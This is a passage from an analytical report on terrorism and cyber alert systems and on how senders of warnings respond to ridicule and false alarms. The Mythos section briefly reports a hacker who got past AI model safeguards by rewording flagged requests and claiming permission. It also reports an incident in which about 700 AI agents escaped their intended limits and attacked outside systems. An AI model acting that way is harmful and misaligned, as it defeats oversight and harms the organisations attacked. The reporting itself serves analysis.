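| August 2006 | Aviation | A plot against flights from Britain | More than four years |

The aviation alert was at red for three days for flights from Britain. It was still at orange on 2 November 2010, according to DHS's *Homeland Security Advisory System* (2010).

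Narrower alerts lasted longer than the five nationwide ones, which ended within 30 days, perhaps because every city was paying for overtime and complained. An alert for one industry annoys fewer people, so officials feel less pressure to end it. Narrowing an alert is still right, but a narrow alert needs a fixed end date even more than a broad one does.

DHS was also inconsistent about why it lowered the level. It ended the 2003 alerts because intelligence had changed or a risky date had passed, but it ended the 2004 and 2005 alerts because banks and transit systems now had better permanent security. People who saw the level fall to yellow couldn't tell from the colour whether the threat had fallen or security had improved. DHS had raised the level in July 2005 even while announcing that it had no specific, credible information about an imminent attack in the United States.

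### Evidence or earned confidence

The federal government could not order states, cities or companies to protect themselves, so an alert had to persuade them that protection was worth its cost. Shapiro and Cohen argue that there are only two ways to do this. The government can share its evidence, or it can earn enough confidence that its word is sufficient. They set out the reasoning with Bayes's rule, which gives the probability people should assign to something after receiving new information. If A is an attack and B is an alert, then after an alert:

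Pr(A | B) = Pr(A) × Pr(B | A) / Pr(B)

Pr(B) = Pr(A) × Pr(B | A) + Pr(not A) × Pr(B | not A)

Pr(B | not A) is the chance that the government issues an alert when no attack is coming. Each apparent false alarm raises people's estimate of it, which lowers their estimate of Pr(A | B), the chance that an attack is coming when there is an alert. If the alert covers N equally likely targets and an attack would hit one of them, each target's chance of being hit is Pr(A | B) / N. By the cost-loss rule, a target's owner should pay for protection only if that chance exceeds C / L, the cost of protection divided by the loss it would prevent.

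Suppose there is a 1% chance of an attack this month and the government would issue an alert before 80% of attacks. People who trust the government think it issues an alert in 2% of months when no attack is coming, and people who distrust it think the figure is 20%. The table shows each target's chance of being hit after an alert.

| | Alert covers 100 targets | Alert covers 10 targets |
|---|---|---|
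| Trusted sender | 0.29% | 2.9% |
| Distrusted sender | 0.04% | 0.39% |

An owner with a threshold of 1% would act only on the narrow alert from the trusted sender. A distrusted sender could still get a response by naming three targets or fewer, which in practice would require sharing its evidence.

Shapiro and Cohen prefer building public confidence in alerts to publishing the evidence behind them, because publishing intelligence can expose its source and because organisations left out of a specific warning may relax. But confidence erodes, because a successful alert, like a successful patch, prevents the attack and so looks the same as a false alarm. Officials can say that the alert worked, but they would also say so after a false alarm.

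One proposed remedy draws on research into procedural fairness, which found that people are more willing to follow an authority they can't check if they think it decides by a fair process. The government would agree specific measures with states and companies in advance, along with the kind of intelligence needed to trigger each one. A colour alone would require only cheap precautions, such as updating contact lists, but the government could also order "orange with measures A and C" for one region. More expensive measures would require stronger evidence, so a chemical company asked to double its guards could infer how serious the intelligence was without seeing it.

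Shapiro and Cohen's idea was untested when they proposed it, and they acknowledged that the negotiations would be expensive. The original plan for the scale had collapsed partly because local governments had to do this work and got nothing in return. Shapiro and Cohen suggested starting with the 46 most threatened urban areas and making participation a condition of federal grants.

Their formula needs one change for cyberattacks. Dividing by N assumes that the attacker hits a single target, but a group with automated tools can attack hundreds of organisations in the same month, as in the October 2026 campaign against more than 200. Each recipient's risk depends on the share of the warned group that attackers will break into. A broad cyber alert can therefore be more persuasive than an equally broad terrorism alert, if the sender can say roughly what that share is.

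### The 2009 review

In 2009 a task force of former officials, mayors, police chiefs and executives reviewed the scale for DHS. Its report, whose main themes Security Debrief reproduces, found that the scale worked reasonably well for institutions, which had built plans around it, but poorly for the public. Half the members thought the colours were clear and easy to understand and wanted to keep them, and half thought they had lost too much credibility to save. The Homeland Security Advisory Council's *Summary of Teleconference Held on September 15, 2009* (2009) shows that the council still approved the report unanimously, because the members agreed about nearly everything else.

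They wanted alerts to cover particular regions and industries instead of the whole country, and to describe the threat and the steps people could take. They proposed replacing the five levels with three, starting at "guarded", acknowledging that the two lowest existing levels, green and blue, had never been used. After each alert, DHS would tell the public what had happened to the threat.

Their most useful recommendation was that an alert should fall back to guarded within 15 days unless credible intelligence justified keeping it. "The escalators need to run both ways," they wrote. Officials would have to decide to continue an alert, whereas under the old scale they had to decide to end one. Only two of the eight orange alerts, those of September 2002 and May 2003, had lasted less than 15 days.

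### Expiry dates and the National Terrorism Advisory System

DHS replaced its colour-coded alert levels in 2011 with the National Terrorism Advisory System (NTAS). It has two kinds of alert, "elevated" for a credible threat and "imminent" for one that is also specific and about to happen. Each alert has an expiry date, and according to the public guide posted by the Village of Bensenville, there will be no constant blanket warning.

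Grossman found that the system had issued no alerts from its start until May 2015, a period of four years, and judged it to be as broken as its predecessor. The lack of alerts alone doesn't prove that, because a system with a high threshold should issue few. But the public couldn't tell whether DHS had seen no credible threat or had decided not to announce one.

DHS then added a lower tier, the bulletin, for developments it thought the public should know about but that did not justify an alert. Bulletins also have expiry dates, but DHS could easily get around them by issuing another bulletin. A DHS list shows a general bulletin about the continuing terrorist threat in May 2017 and another in November 2017 that ran until May 2018. When Security Magazine published *DHS issues national terrorism alert due to recent acts of targeted violence*, the department had issued seven bulletins since January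 2021, and the newest replaced one that had not yet expired. An expiry date forces an official to decide whether to renew a bulletin, but if nobody has set conditions for renewal, renewing is the safe choice for that official.

More recently, DHS has used the system sparingly. Chemical Facility Security News' *DHS Publishes Iran-related NTAS Bulletin* (2025) reports that the last of those bulletins expired in November 2023 and the next came on 22 June 2025, the day after American strikes on Iran. DHS's *National Terrorism Advisory System Bulletin* (2025) warned of low-level cyberattacks, among other threats, and was set to expire in three months. It was one of the better uses of the system because it tied the warning to a particular event and had a plausible time limit.

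The NTAS page has been empty at times when officials saw a threat. When the United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, no bulletin followed. HSToday's *Iran Strike Operation Epic Fury Underway* (2026) reported that nobody had managed the NTAS website since 17 February because funding had lapsed. In mid-March Salon (2026) reported that there were still no current advisories. That September a DHS spokesperson described the terrorism threat as "heightened", and ABC News' *Federal bulletin issued ahead of 9/11 anniversary* (2026) reported on a separate federal bulletin its journalists had seen.

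A bill in Congress addresses the missing rules. Pou's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 7448* (2026) would require DHS to write a strategy for modernising the National Terrorism Advisory System, and the strategy must consider criteria for the "issuance and sunset" of alerts. The House Committee on Homeland Security approved the bill on 24 June, according to CBO's *Modernizing and Improving the National Terrorism Advisory System Act of 2026* (2026).

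### Shields Up

CISA launched its "Shields Up" campaign in February 2022, when it feared that cyberattacks linked to Russia's invasion of Ukraine would reach American companies. Like an alert level, the campaign asked every organisation to be more careful than usual for a while, but CISA set no date or condition for ending it. Four months later, a MeriTalk article still referred to "however long" the campaign would last.

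Peterson (2022), a specialist in industrial control systems, asked CISA's director, Jen Easterly, when the shields would come down. Easterly replied that the country might move to "Shields Normal" instead. In a joint article, she and Inglis, then the national cyber director, called the situation a "new normal". In November 2023 CISA and its partners launched a second campaign, "Shields Ready", which CISA (2023) describes as a sustained effort to improve resilience. The announcement from FEMA, the federal emergency agency, still described Shields Up in the present tense, 21 months after that first campaign began.

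Peterson's explanation is convincing. Most of what CISA asked for, such as patching and stronger logins, was necessary long before the invasion and would remain so after it, so nobody could sensibly tell companies to stop. By Peterson's account, the only requests that suited a temporary threat were to watch more closely for intruders and to report smaller incidents. If CISA had limited Shields Up to those two, it could have ended the campaign without appearing to withdraw good advice.

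### Britain's arrangements for heightened threat

The NCSC also responded to the crisis over Ukraine in early 2022 with guidance for periods when the cyber threat is greater than usual. The guidance sets no national alert level. It describes heightened alert as a temporary state that an organisation enters when its own risk changes, for example because attackers are exploiting a new flaw in software it uses or because of international tension. The basic steps check that existing defences work, such as testing that backups can be restored. Larger organisations can go further by patching more aggressively even if this causes some disruption, delaying system changes unrelated to security, or temporarily running a reduced service.

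These further steps are too expensive to keep up for years, so an organisation can scale them back when the threat eases. That summer, with the war continuing, the NCSC added advice for a long period of strain, suggesting that organisations revisit decisions made in the first rush and share out the work so that security staff could rest. CISA dealt with the same problem by redefining the emergency as normal, which did not reduce the workload.

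The British approach leaves the judgement to people who know their own systems, but many of them know little about the threat. The hospital trusts that overestimated their readiness before WannaCry would probably also have misjudged when to go on alert. The approach also gives competitors, suppliers and regulators no common signal to respond to together, and no one announces when the alert is over.

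### A three-level scale for water utilities

An alert scale for one sector can combine Shapiro and Cohen's agreed actions with the task force's automatic lowering. Suppose 100 water utilities use the same make of remote-access gateway, which lets engineers control pumps from off site. The utilities, their regulator and the national cyber agency agree on the scale below before any attack. The figures are invented.

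| | Standing precautions | Heightened | Emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | None; always in force | AI-enabled break-ins at three of the 100 within 14 days | Break-ins at four within three days, or one in which attackers control pumps or water treatment |
| Audience | All water utilities | The 100 with the gateway, and its maker | The same, plus local emergency services |
| Agreed actions | Automatic updates, tested backups, practice at running pumps by hand | Patch the gateway within 48 hours, allow remote access only by appointment, check for intruders every evening and weekend | Disconnect the gateway, staff the plant day and night, search for intruders |
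| Extra cost per utility | None beyond the normal budget | £1,500 a day, or £21,000 | £12,000 a day, or £36,000 |
| Automatic end | Yearly review of the actions | After 14 days | After three days, when it falls to heightened |

The triggers come from the cost-loss rule. If a break-in costs £2 million and the heightened measures prevent half of break-ins, the measures are worth paying £21,000 for when a utility's chance of a break-in that fortnight is above 2.1%. That is about two break-ins among 100 utilities, so three in the last fortnight are enough if the next fortnight is similar. The emergency measures cost more, which raises the threshold to 3.6% on the same assumptions and the trigger to four break-ins. A single case of attackers controlling drinking water treatment is enough because the harm could be much greater than £2 million.

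These numbers assume the agency hears about every break-in. If utilities report only half of them, two reports would justify either alert. The group would also have to agree on what counts as AI-enabled. It might do better to drop that condition, since the agreed actions would be the same without it. AI would then affect the scale mainly because it makes the triggers more likely to be met and leaves less time to respond, which is a reason to agree on the actions in advance.

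Suppose three break-ins trigger the heightened level on 1 March. It will end on 15 March unless the agency can show that the trigger has been met again. On 9 March attackers take control of one utility's pumps, and the emergency level begins. The gateways come off the network that evening. If no more utilities are hit, the level falls back to heightened on 12 March and to standing precautions on 15 March. The agency then reports how many utilities the attackers tried to break into, how many installed the patch on time and what the alert cost. The utilities can use these figures, which the colour scale's orange alerts did not provide, to renegotiate the triggers.

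An engineer at a small utility who gets the emergency alert at 2 a.m. already knows the gateway can be disconnected safely, because the staff have practised it. The three levels would also stay useful if an alert proved unnecessary, because a false heightened alert costs each utility at most £21,000, which its managers accepted beforehand.

### Objections to alert levels

Alert levels are open to political manipulation. An anonymous official admitted at the time that the Bush administration lowered the level to yellow in February 2003 so that it could raise it again when the Iraq war began without going to red. DHS's chronology attributes the change to a review of intelligence and the end of a Muslim religious period. Research that Shapiro and Cohen cite found that major terrorism warnings raised President Bush's approval rating by about 2.75 percentage points, after allowing for the economy.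 Tom Ridge, the first head of DHS, later recalled that other officials had sometimes pressed to raise the level and "we said, 'For that?'"

Published triggers make this harder but can't prevent it. In 2003, DHS adopted a strict internal standard that required credible and detailed evidence of an imminent attack, then broke it in July 2005. If the trigger is published as three break-ins, water utilities can ask for evidence of all three. Even so, a dated warning about a specific event can become a partisan dispute. The day after the June 2025 bulletin, House Homeland Security Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Thompson Statement on Threats to the Homeland* (2025) blamed the increased threat on President Trump's actions.

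A low level may also falsely reassure people. This worry probably explains why the colour scale never reached green or blue, since no official would want to have declared a low risk the day before an attack. But if the lower levels are never used, the usual level gives no information. The water utilities' lowest level avoids the problem by describing what people do instead of how safe they are. A public page should also show when somebody last reviewed the threat, so that readers don't take an unattended website as a sign that the threat is low, as they could have in March 2026.

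The remaining objection is that a single national alert level suits few people. Rural communities with no obvious terrorist target found the nationwide alerts confusing and expensive. When Shapiro and Cohen compared countries, those with longer experience of terrorism, including Britain, France and Israel, had avoided broad public alerts like the American ones. The objection is strongest for households. Their precautions, which are software updates, family code words and calls back to a known number, stay the same however active attackers are, so an agency would have nothing new to ask of them when it raised the alert level.

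## Responding when a warning is mocked or proves wrong

Comedians began joking about the colour-coded terrorism scale within days of its launch in March 2002. On 14 March the television host Jay Leno told viewers that officials had added plaid in case Scotland attacked, according to Ergoweb's *Terrorism Alert Scheme Setback Invites Look at “Colorful” Systems*. People who issue warnings fear that an audience that laughs at one warning will ignore the next. This is plausible but hard to test, because mockery tends to come with false alarms and vague advice, which also put people off warnings.

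Ridicule of a warning could weaken the response to later threats in four ways. The audience may stop believing the sender, or journalists may take the sender's next warning less seriously. People who believe the next warning may be embarrassed to be seen taking precautions. The sender may also stop issuing warnings. A sender who has lost credibility needs to show evidence, but evidence won't help an employee who believes the warning and is afraid of looking foolish in front of colleagues.

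### The colour scale and lost credibility

Shapiro and Cohen argue that derision was both a result and a cause of the scale's failure, because the media treated the scale less seriously as it lost credibility, and this damaged its credibility further. By August 2004, 38% of likely voters believed officials might be using the alerts for political reasons. In another poll that month, 40% of the public thought increases in the level were at least partly political. John Kerry, the Democratic presidential candidate, promised to abolish the scale.

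The order of events suggests that jokes alone did little damage. Leno mocked the scale six months before the first orange alert, yet Phoenix responded strongly to that alert and Utah raised its own state level. Both did less for later alerts. Utah's officials said the later alerts lacked specific information, and many local governments were paying for the extra security themselves. These would be good reasons to stop responding even if nobody had mocked the scale.

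The content of the mockery probably matters more than the amount. In Shapiro and Cohen's formula, an alert is less persuasive if people think the government often issues one when no attack is coming. Unlike a joke about plaid, the accusation that the president raises the level whenever he is in political trouble gives people a reason to think so, and the pollsters found that many people believed it. Issuers can therefore ignore most jokes about colours, logos and acronyms, but they need to answer jokes that contain a claim about their motives or accuracy.

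The evidence about the media comes mainly from August 2006, when DHS raised the threat level to red for flights from Britain. Over the next five days, the five major New York newspapers ran 24 stories containing the words "terror" and "alert", and only six mentioned the colours. Shapiro and Cohen note that reporters concentrated on the plot and the new rules for hand luggage. This shows that the scale had become marginal, but not that ridicule was the cause. Passengers needed to know what they could carry on board, and they couldn't learn that from the colour.

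Experts criticised the alarm over AI hacking in spring 2026, but journalists still widely covered the Five Eyes statement that June. Fadilpašić (2026) reported on it for TechRadar in *'Act now'*, under a headline saying that AI models specialised for cyberattacks were "only months away". This was stronger than the statement's warning that risk assumptions could go out of date within months. People who issue warnings may have as much trouble with journalists who exaggerate them as with journalists who mock them.

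### Embarrassment and "jeer pressure"

*Is It You or Is It Me?*, by the psychologists Janes and Olson, reviews their experiments on how watching someone else being ridiculed affects people. In one, published in 2000, participants watched eight minutes of a stand-up comedian who made fun of another person, made fun of himself or told jokes without a target. They then rated cartoons on a form that already showed ratings supposedly left by earlier participants. The researchers had made up these ratings, giving the funniest cartoons the lowest scores. Participants who had watched the comedian ridicule someone else copied the false ratings more than the other two groups did.

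They also seemed more afraid of failing. In a ring-toss game, they tended to stand either very close to the peg, where success was easy, or so far away that nobody could blame them for missing. A second experiment had similar results with a video about changing a bicycle tyre. In one version, an assistant mocked the instructor's mistakes. People who watched that version were also quicker to recognise words such as "humiliated" on a screen, which suggests that rejection was on their minds. Janes and Olson call the effect "jeer pressure".

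The experiments suggest that people who see others mocked become more likely to do what everyone else is doing, though none of the experiments involved warnings and the researchers measured the effects minutes after the video. An employee who has heard a colleague teased for calling back to check a payment request will probably stop doing it if nobody else in the office does, but fear of being teased would keep the employee calling back if everyone else does.

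Ridicule can support advice. Janes and Olson describe a 1981 study in which university students received a handout with cartoons mocking those who skipped the course reading, a handout that insulted them without humour, or a gentle reminder. The students who got the cartoons did best on a surprise quiz. Employers should be wary of copying this, because staff who fear mockery for clicking on a fraudulent link may not report it. Making the precaution compulsory is safer. An employee who must call back before every large payment doesn't look nervous or distrustful, and can tell an impatient director that the call is required.

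### Issuers who stop warning

Ridicule did not stop the agencies from warning in 2026. A month after Reuters reported that experts thought fears of AI hacking were overstated, the Five Eyes issued their statement, and warnings continued through the autumn. But these were large agencies whose job is to warn. A junior analyst who decides not to report a suspicion after colleagues laughed at the last one leaves no record, so the cases that would best show ridicule discouraging warnings are the hardest to find.

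After heavy criticism, DHS became more reluctant to raise the threat level. It adopted its stricter standard in 2003 and, from 2004, limited each orange alert to one industry. The criticism did some good, because narrower alerts were an improvement, but caution may also help explain why the next system issued no alerts for four years.

The cost-loss rule can show how much companies lose when an agency warns less often because it was mocked. Suppose an agency normally warns about any flaw with more than a 1% chance of causing a breach, but raises its threshold to 5% after being mocked. It then says nothing about a flaw with a 4% chance. With a £20,000 patch and a £2 million breach, as in the earlier example, each company that would have patched loses £60,000 on average. If 300 companies would have patched, their combined expected loss is £18 million.

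### A false alarm, a prevented failure and a bad statistic

The colour scale's critics could rarely prove that a particular alert was wrong, but Hawaii's missile alert was clearly false. At 8:07 a.m. on 13 January 2018, an employee of the state's emergency agency mistook a drill for a real attack and sent a warning to phones, televisions and radios that a ballistic missile was on its way. The agency took 38 minutes to send a retraction through the same channels.

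Murthy, Krishna and colleagues (2019), in *Public Health Emergency Risk Communication and Social Media Reactions*, compared tweets from those 38 minutes with tweets from the next 38. Leaving out reposts, they found 5,880 tweets before the correction and 8,650 after it. At first people tried to make sense of the alert, passed it on, asked whether it was real and expressed fear. Anger at the agency and distrust of the system emerged as themes only after the correction, when one person asked, "How can we trust the emergency alarm now?"

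After the correction, people also complained that they had not known how to shelter from a missile. They would have had the same problem if the alert had been real, and the correction did not solve it. The study did not measure whether people responded less to later alerts, and its search may have included people nowhere near Hawaii. It shows that distrust can follow a false alarm within minutes, but not how long it lasts.

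The year 2000 computer problem was a real danger, though its size is disputed. Many older programs stored years as two digits and would have read 2000 as 1900. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, few serious failures followed, and many people came to see the warnings as needless panic.

Repair teams found many Y2K faults in testing, but some that they missed did harm. In Sheffield, England, a computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, so more than 150 of them received wrong estimates of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. However, the economist John Quiggin pointed out in 2005 that countries that had done much less had not suffered much more, and he argued that much of the work could have waited until something broke. Those countries may have depended less on old custom-built programs, and they also benefited from fixes that software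 makers had paid for elsewhere. The repairs probably prevented serious harm, and some of the spending was probably unnecessary.

The joke about Y2K was unfair to the programmers who made the repairs, but its effect on later warnings is uncertain. The date could not recur, so any loss of trust would have had to affect warnings about other threats from other senders. The clearer lesson is that the programmers could not easily prove the value of their work on 1 January 2000, because the failures that a successful repair or security patch prevents are never seen.

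Some mockery is deserved. A 2025 working paper from MIT's business school and the security company Safe Security claimed that AI was behind about 80% of ransomware attacks. Security researchers derided it, and the school reportedly took it down. Specialists could check the claim against their own work. If it were true and AI left traces, someone who had investigated 50 ransomware cases should have seen signs of AI in about 40. Investigators who had seen almost none had good reason to mock the claim.

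The investigators' experience showed that nobody could support a figure like 80%, but it could not rule out AI involvement, because AI can help criminals without leaving a trace, for example by writing a convincing email. Safe Security also sold protection against such attacks, which made the paper easy to dismiss as marketing. People who heard about the withdrawal may have become more sceptical of sounder reports of AI-assisted crime a year later, though nobody can tell how many did.

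### The Mythos warnings of 2026

On 7 April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous for general release. Anthropic said it had used the model to find thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system. It gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could fix their software first. The programme included up to $100 million in credits for using Anthropic's models. Anthropic aimed to eventually release models of this kind widely, once it had better safeguards.

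The British government's AI Security Institute tested the model and described the results more cautiously. Its report, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, found that Mythos succeeded in 73% of expert-level hacking exercises, none of which any model could complete a year earlier. Mythos was also the first model to finish a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which it did in three of ten attempts. The simulation had no active defenders and did not penalise the model for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended system.

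Some of the mockery appeared within a week. flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, a blog post illustrated with sad-trombone jokes, called the threat "ALL marketing and no real results". It also made a serious point about one of Anthropic's main demonstrations, in which Mythos tried to exploit flaws in the Firefox browser. The model took full control in 181 of 250 attempts, or 72.4%. But a different model had found the flaws, Mozilla had already patched them, and the test left out some of the browser's defences. When Anthropic removed the two easiest flaws, the success rate fell to 4.4%.

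Anthropic had disclosed those limits in its own technical document, but a reader who saw only the headline number of 181 would not have known that nearly all of the successes relied on two flaws. The post was weaker where it argued that small, cheap models could do the same work. The security company AISLE had tested such models on flaws that Anthropic had already publicised, and recognising a flaw in code known to contain one is much easier than finding it in a whole operating system.

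Ministers backed the warning on 15 April. In *AI cyber threats*, Kendall and Jarvis (2026), the technology secretary and the security minister, told business leaders that Mythos was "substantially more capable" at cyberattacks than any model the institute had assessed. They said the capabilities of leading models were doubling every four months, compared with every eight months previously. They asked businesses to take three ordinary steps: discuss cyber risk at board level, get a basic security certificate called Cyber Essentials, and sign up for the NCSC's free service that alerts organisations to possible attacks. They said the precautions against AI-driven attacks were the same as those against traditional ones.

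A week later Ofcom, the communications regulator, passed the message on to operators of essential services. It described Mythos as both "incrementally more capable" at exploiting flaws and "a clear escalation". An operator who received both letters could reasonably have wondered whether the advance was large or small. Officials who repeat a warning should copy the original assessment, because any difference in wording looks like a disagreement.

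Opinion was divided among people who did not sell AI models. The developer Simon Willison thought the risks credible and the restricted release a reasonable trade-off. By 20 May, Reuters' *Fears of unfettered hacking spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI model overstated* (2026) was reporting that many practitioners found the wider reaction overblown. Isaac Evans, head of the security company Semgrep, called the model "a real technical advance" but said that what was known about its use in the field did not justify the response. Another researcher with early access said that finding flaws was no longer the difficulty, and that organisations struggled to check, rank and fix them without breaking their systems.

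On 11 June 2026 the research group Epoch AI published *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, a review of the public evidence. It distinguished finding a flaw from exploiting it, two skills that much of the debate had conflated. It combined about 15 tests, mostly of exploitation, into one index and found that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. Some people who had said the two models were equal had been looking at results from an earlier version of Mythos.

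The evidence on finding flaws was much less clear. Across 21 organisations, the number of newly published serious flaws was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above in May. But Project Glasswing had paid for a great deal of searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same money. In curl, a data-transfer tool whose code other AI tools had already checked, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos's abilities "aren't just 'hype'", and that its advantage in searching probably lay in fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws mattered.

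Meanwhile, attackers were managing without Mythos. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a hacker of modest skill who broke into at least 14 companies with help from two older commercial models. In more than 1,000 sessions, the models' safeguards flagged only ten requests. He reworded them and said he had permission. Uren argues that a free model running on the hacker's own computer could now do the same job, and that governments should put their effort into defence.

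The attacks the NCSC reported in November exploited old weaknesses with cheap open models or resold access, which fits that account better than Anthropic's. The table compares the main claims from the spring with the evidence by early December.

| Claim in spring 2026 | Evidence by early December |
|---|---|
| Anthropic: Mythos is a leap in finding and exploiting flaws | A large gain in exploiting them, an unclear one in finding them |
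| Anthropic: the spread of such abilities could have severe effects | Attacks rose from September, but mainly through old weaknesses and without Mythos |
| Kendall and Jarvis: ordinary firms are at risk, and standard precautions protect them | The NCSC said good practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen |
| Practitioners: Mythos-level models will not immediately make new kinds of attack possible | Techniques stayed the same, but attacks became faster, cheaper and more common |
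| flyingpenguin: AI wins only where defences are absent | Newer models took over a better-defended test network, though one without human defenders |

The events of the autumn did not fully vindicate either the sceptics or those who had raised the alarm. Sceptics were right that attackers did not need a secret model or unknown flaws, but anyone who relaxed because of their scorn was poorly prepared by September. Those who raised the alarm correctly predicted that AI would soon make attacks easier, though any who implied that restricting one model would hold back the danger were wrong. The ministers' advice held up best because it did not depend on how good Mythos was.

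### Does doom rhetoric earn its scorn?

The researcher Sean Lawson thinks the problem starts with the people who issue the warnings. In October 2026 the news site Axios reported that AI companies were rehearsing for "the day after" a catastrophe within six to 12 months, probably a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, power or water. Lawson replied in *The Day After 2* (2026) that American cyber policy had followed this script for thirty years. In his account, people who follow the script treat disaster as inevitable, assume that the public will panic and say that only the aftermath will make Washington act. Journalists then report the scenario as evidence of the threat.

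Lawson traces the phrase to *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war. The research organisation RAND later borrowed the title for its war games. A 1996 RAND study described a scenario in which Iran launched devastating cyberattacks on its neighbours and the United States. Lawson writes that in the actual war with Iran, cyberattacks have so far been the least effective of Iran's responses. He accepts that planning for disasters is worthwhile, but he objects to stories that use fear to win policies that suit the storyteller. He says such stories often backfire.

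Ciaran Martin, a former head of the NCSC, made a more technical version of this objection in September. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had warned that a swarm of AI agents might take over the internet within six to 12 months and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Martin called this "a thought experiment masquerading as an evidence-based warning" (Brenner, 2026, *AI Security Risks*). The scenario assumed that network separation, monitoring and every other defence built over three decades would fail together, and it did not explain how one swarm could keep control of so many different systems.

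But Amodei's warning was based on a real incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face, in which about 700 AI agents coordinated an attack, escaped their intended limits and broke into outside systems. Brenner worries that the leap from that incident to the whole internet gives opponents an easy reason to dismiss the incident too.

Even well-founded warnings can be mocked. The orange alert of August 2004 was among the best supported of the eight, with specific information about financial targets. On the day the government issued it, the Democratic politician Howard Dean suggested on television that President Bush used terrorism as a "trump card" whenever he was in difficulty. This partly supports Lawson, because the vaguer alerts before it had made Dean's accusation believable. But it also means that a careful sender can still be ridiculed, since audiences may judge a warning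 by what other people have said before.

Lawson's history shows that many predicted catastrophes have not happened. It is weaker evidence that the predictions made people stop listening, and one of his own examples shows that a frightening story can influence someone able to act on it. President Reagan saw *The Day After* before it was broadcast and wrote in his diary that it had helped to change his mind about nuclear war.

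Senders still have reason to avoid exaggeration if they expect to warn the same people again. Suppose exaggerating raises the response to one warning by ten percentage points but lowers the response to each later warning by one point. After ten more warnings of equal importance, the losses cancel the gain. An author promoting a single book may still benefit overall, but a national agency that issues several warnings a month would be worse off within a few months unless people forget quickly.

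### Correcting, explaining and conceding

A sender who issues a mistaken warning should correct it quickly through the same channels. In Hawaii, several authorities posted on Twitter that the alert was false before the official retraction, but people who had only the message on their phones could not know that. The agency's exercise plans had no all-clear procedure, and its checklist did not include telling its own public information officer. An agency can write a cancellation in advance, name the people who may send it, and practise sending both the warning and the cancellation. It can also require two people to approve the warning before it goes out.

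A correction should identify the error and say whether the advice still applies. After the FBI overstated the effects of one ARTEX attack in its November alert, for example, it could have put this at the top of the new version:

> Correction, 19 November. Our alert of 13 November said that an attack on a backup service had given attackers access to the cloud accounts of more than 2,250 organisations. The evidence shows only attempted sign-ins. Our advice has not changed. If you have already replaced your access keys, you do not need to replace them again.

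If the advice has changed, people who followed it need instructions for undoing what they did. For example, a company that disconnected a gateway because of a false report needs to be told whether it can reconnect it.

The sender should also keep a public record of its warnings and their outcomes, including the warnings that proved wrong. An agency might report that it issued 12 urgent notices in a year, that attacks followed five of them, that it detected none after four, and that it could not tell in the other three cases. It should state beforehand how many of its warnings it expects attacks to follow, because critics will accept a high share of false alarms more easily if the agency predicted it than if it explains it afterward.

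When a precaution has worked, the best answer to "nothing happened" is a comparison with people who did not take it. Suppose 1,000 organisations ran a vulnerable gateway. Attackers broke into three of the 600 that patched in time, or 0.5%, and 40 of the 400 that did not, or 10%. At the unpatched rate, attackers would have broken into about 60 of the 600, so patching may have prevented about 57 break-ins. The real number is probably lower, because organisations that patch promptly tend to be more careful in other ways, and whoever issued the warning should say so. Even a rough figure gives people something to weigh against the joke, and the year 2000 repair teams mostly had no such figure. Agencies need to start collecting the numbers when they issue the warning, because few victims will reconstruct them later.

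Finally, the sender should admit anything it exaggerated. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, Rob Wiblin responded to the charge that his explainer video for 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation concerned with AI risk, had been too alarmist. He said he was "50/50" on whether people had overstated the model's abilities, then set out the case that they had not. Readers could see which part of his argument he doubted and which he still held.

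Joking about one's own mistake may help a little. In a later experiment by Janes and Olson, students respected a poetry instructor more, and found him warmer, when he made gentle fun of himself than when he mocked someone else or made no jokes. That result may not apply to serious false alarms, since people who spent 38 minutes expecting a missile are unlikely to enjoy a joke from the agency responsible.

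A sender can concede a disputed claim much more easily if the advice doesn't depend on it. Before publishing, the sender can delete the most contestable sentence and check whether the recommended action still makes sense. The ministers' letter passes this test. By late May, the ministers could have told business leaders that the advance in finding flaws was less certain than the coverage had suggested, but that unsupported servers still needed replacing.

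## Measuring whether warnings work

An agency that keeps a public record of its warnings can answer its critics, but it also needs to know whether anyone acted on the warnings. Senders usually measure something easier, such as the number of alerts sent. In the year to August 2026, the NCSC's Early Warning service alerted 8,500 organisations to signs of a suspected break-in, according to *NCSC annual review* (Constantin, 2026). That figure doesn't show how many of them looked for the intruder.

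### What to count

Views are the easiest measure to collect and the least informative. Security software often opens the links in incoming email to check them, so a message can register as read before anybody has seen it. People who do read a warning may not act on it, as happened with most people who opened the researchers' website in the notification trials.

Recall is also a poor measure of whether a warning worked. In 2003, most Americans could name the terrorism alert level, but few had changed their routine because of it. Stated intention is an even worse measure for technical work, because a manager who means to patch by Friday may not yet know that nobody can restart the server. Trust can mislead too, since students in the salting experiment most trusted the computer aid that had no influence on their decisions.

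Better measures record what people did.

| Warning about | What to count | What can distort the count |
|---|---|---|
| A software flaw | Exposed systems that owners patched, shielded or disconnected | Outside scans miss internal systems, and some suppliers fix a flaw without changing the version number |
| Payment fraud | Fraudulent requests that staff stopped, and their value | Staff may also hold up genuine payments, so the sender should count those |
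| Stolen passwords | Affected accounts with a new password or two-factor authentication | Some people change one character of the old password |

The time people take to act also matters, but the usual measure, the median time to patch, can be misleading if it leaves out systems that nobody patched. Suppose two notices each go to 1,000 organisations. After the first, 100 organisations patch, with a median of two days, so about 50 patch within two days. After the second, 400 patch, with a median of six days, and 120 of them patch within two days. The second notice did better even over the first two days, despite its longer median. A sender should therefore report the share of all notified organisations that had acted after a day, a week and a month.

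### Releasing a warning in random order

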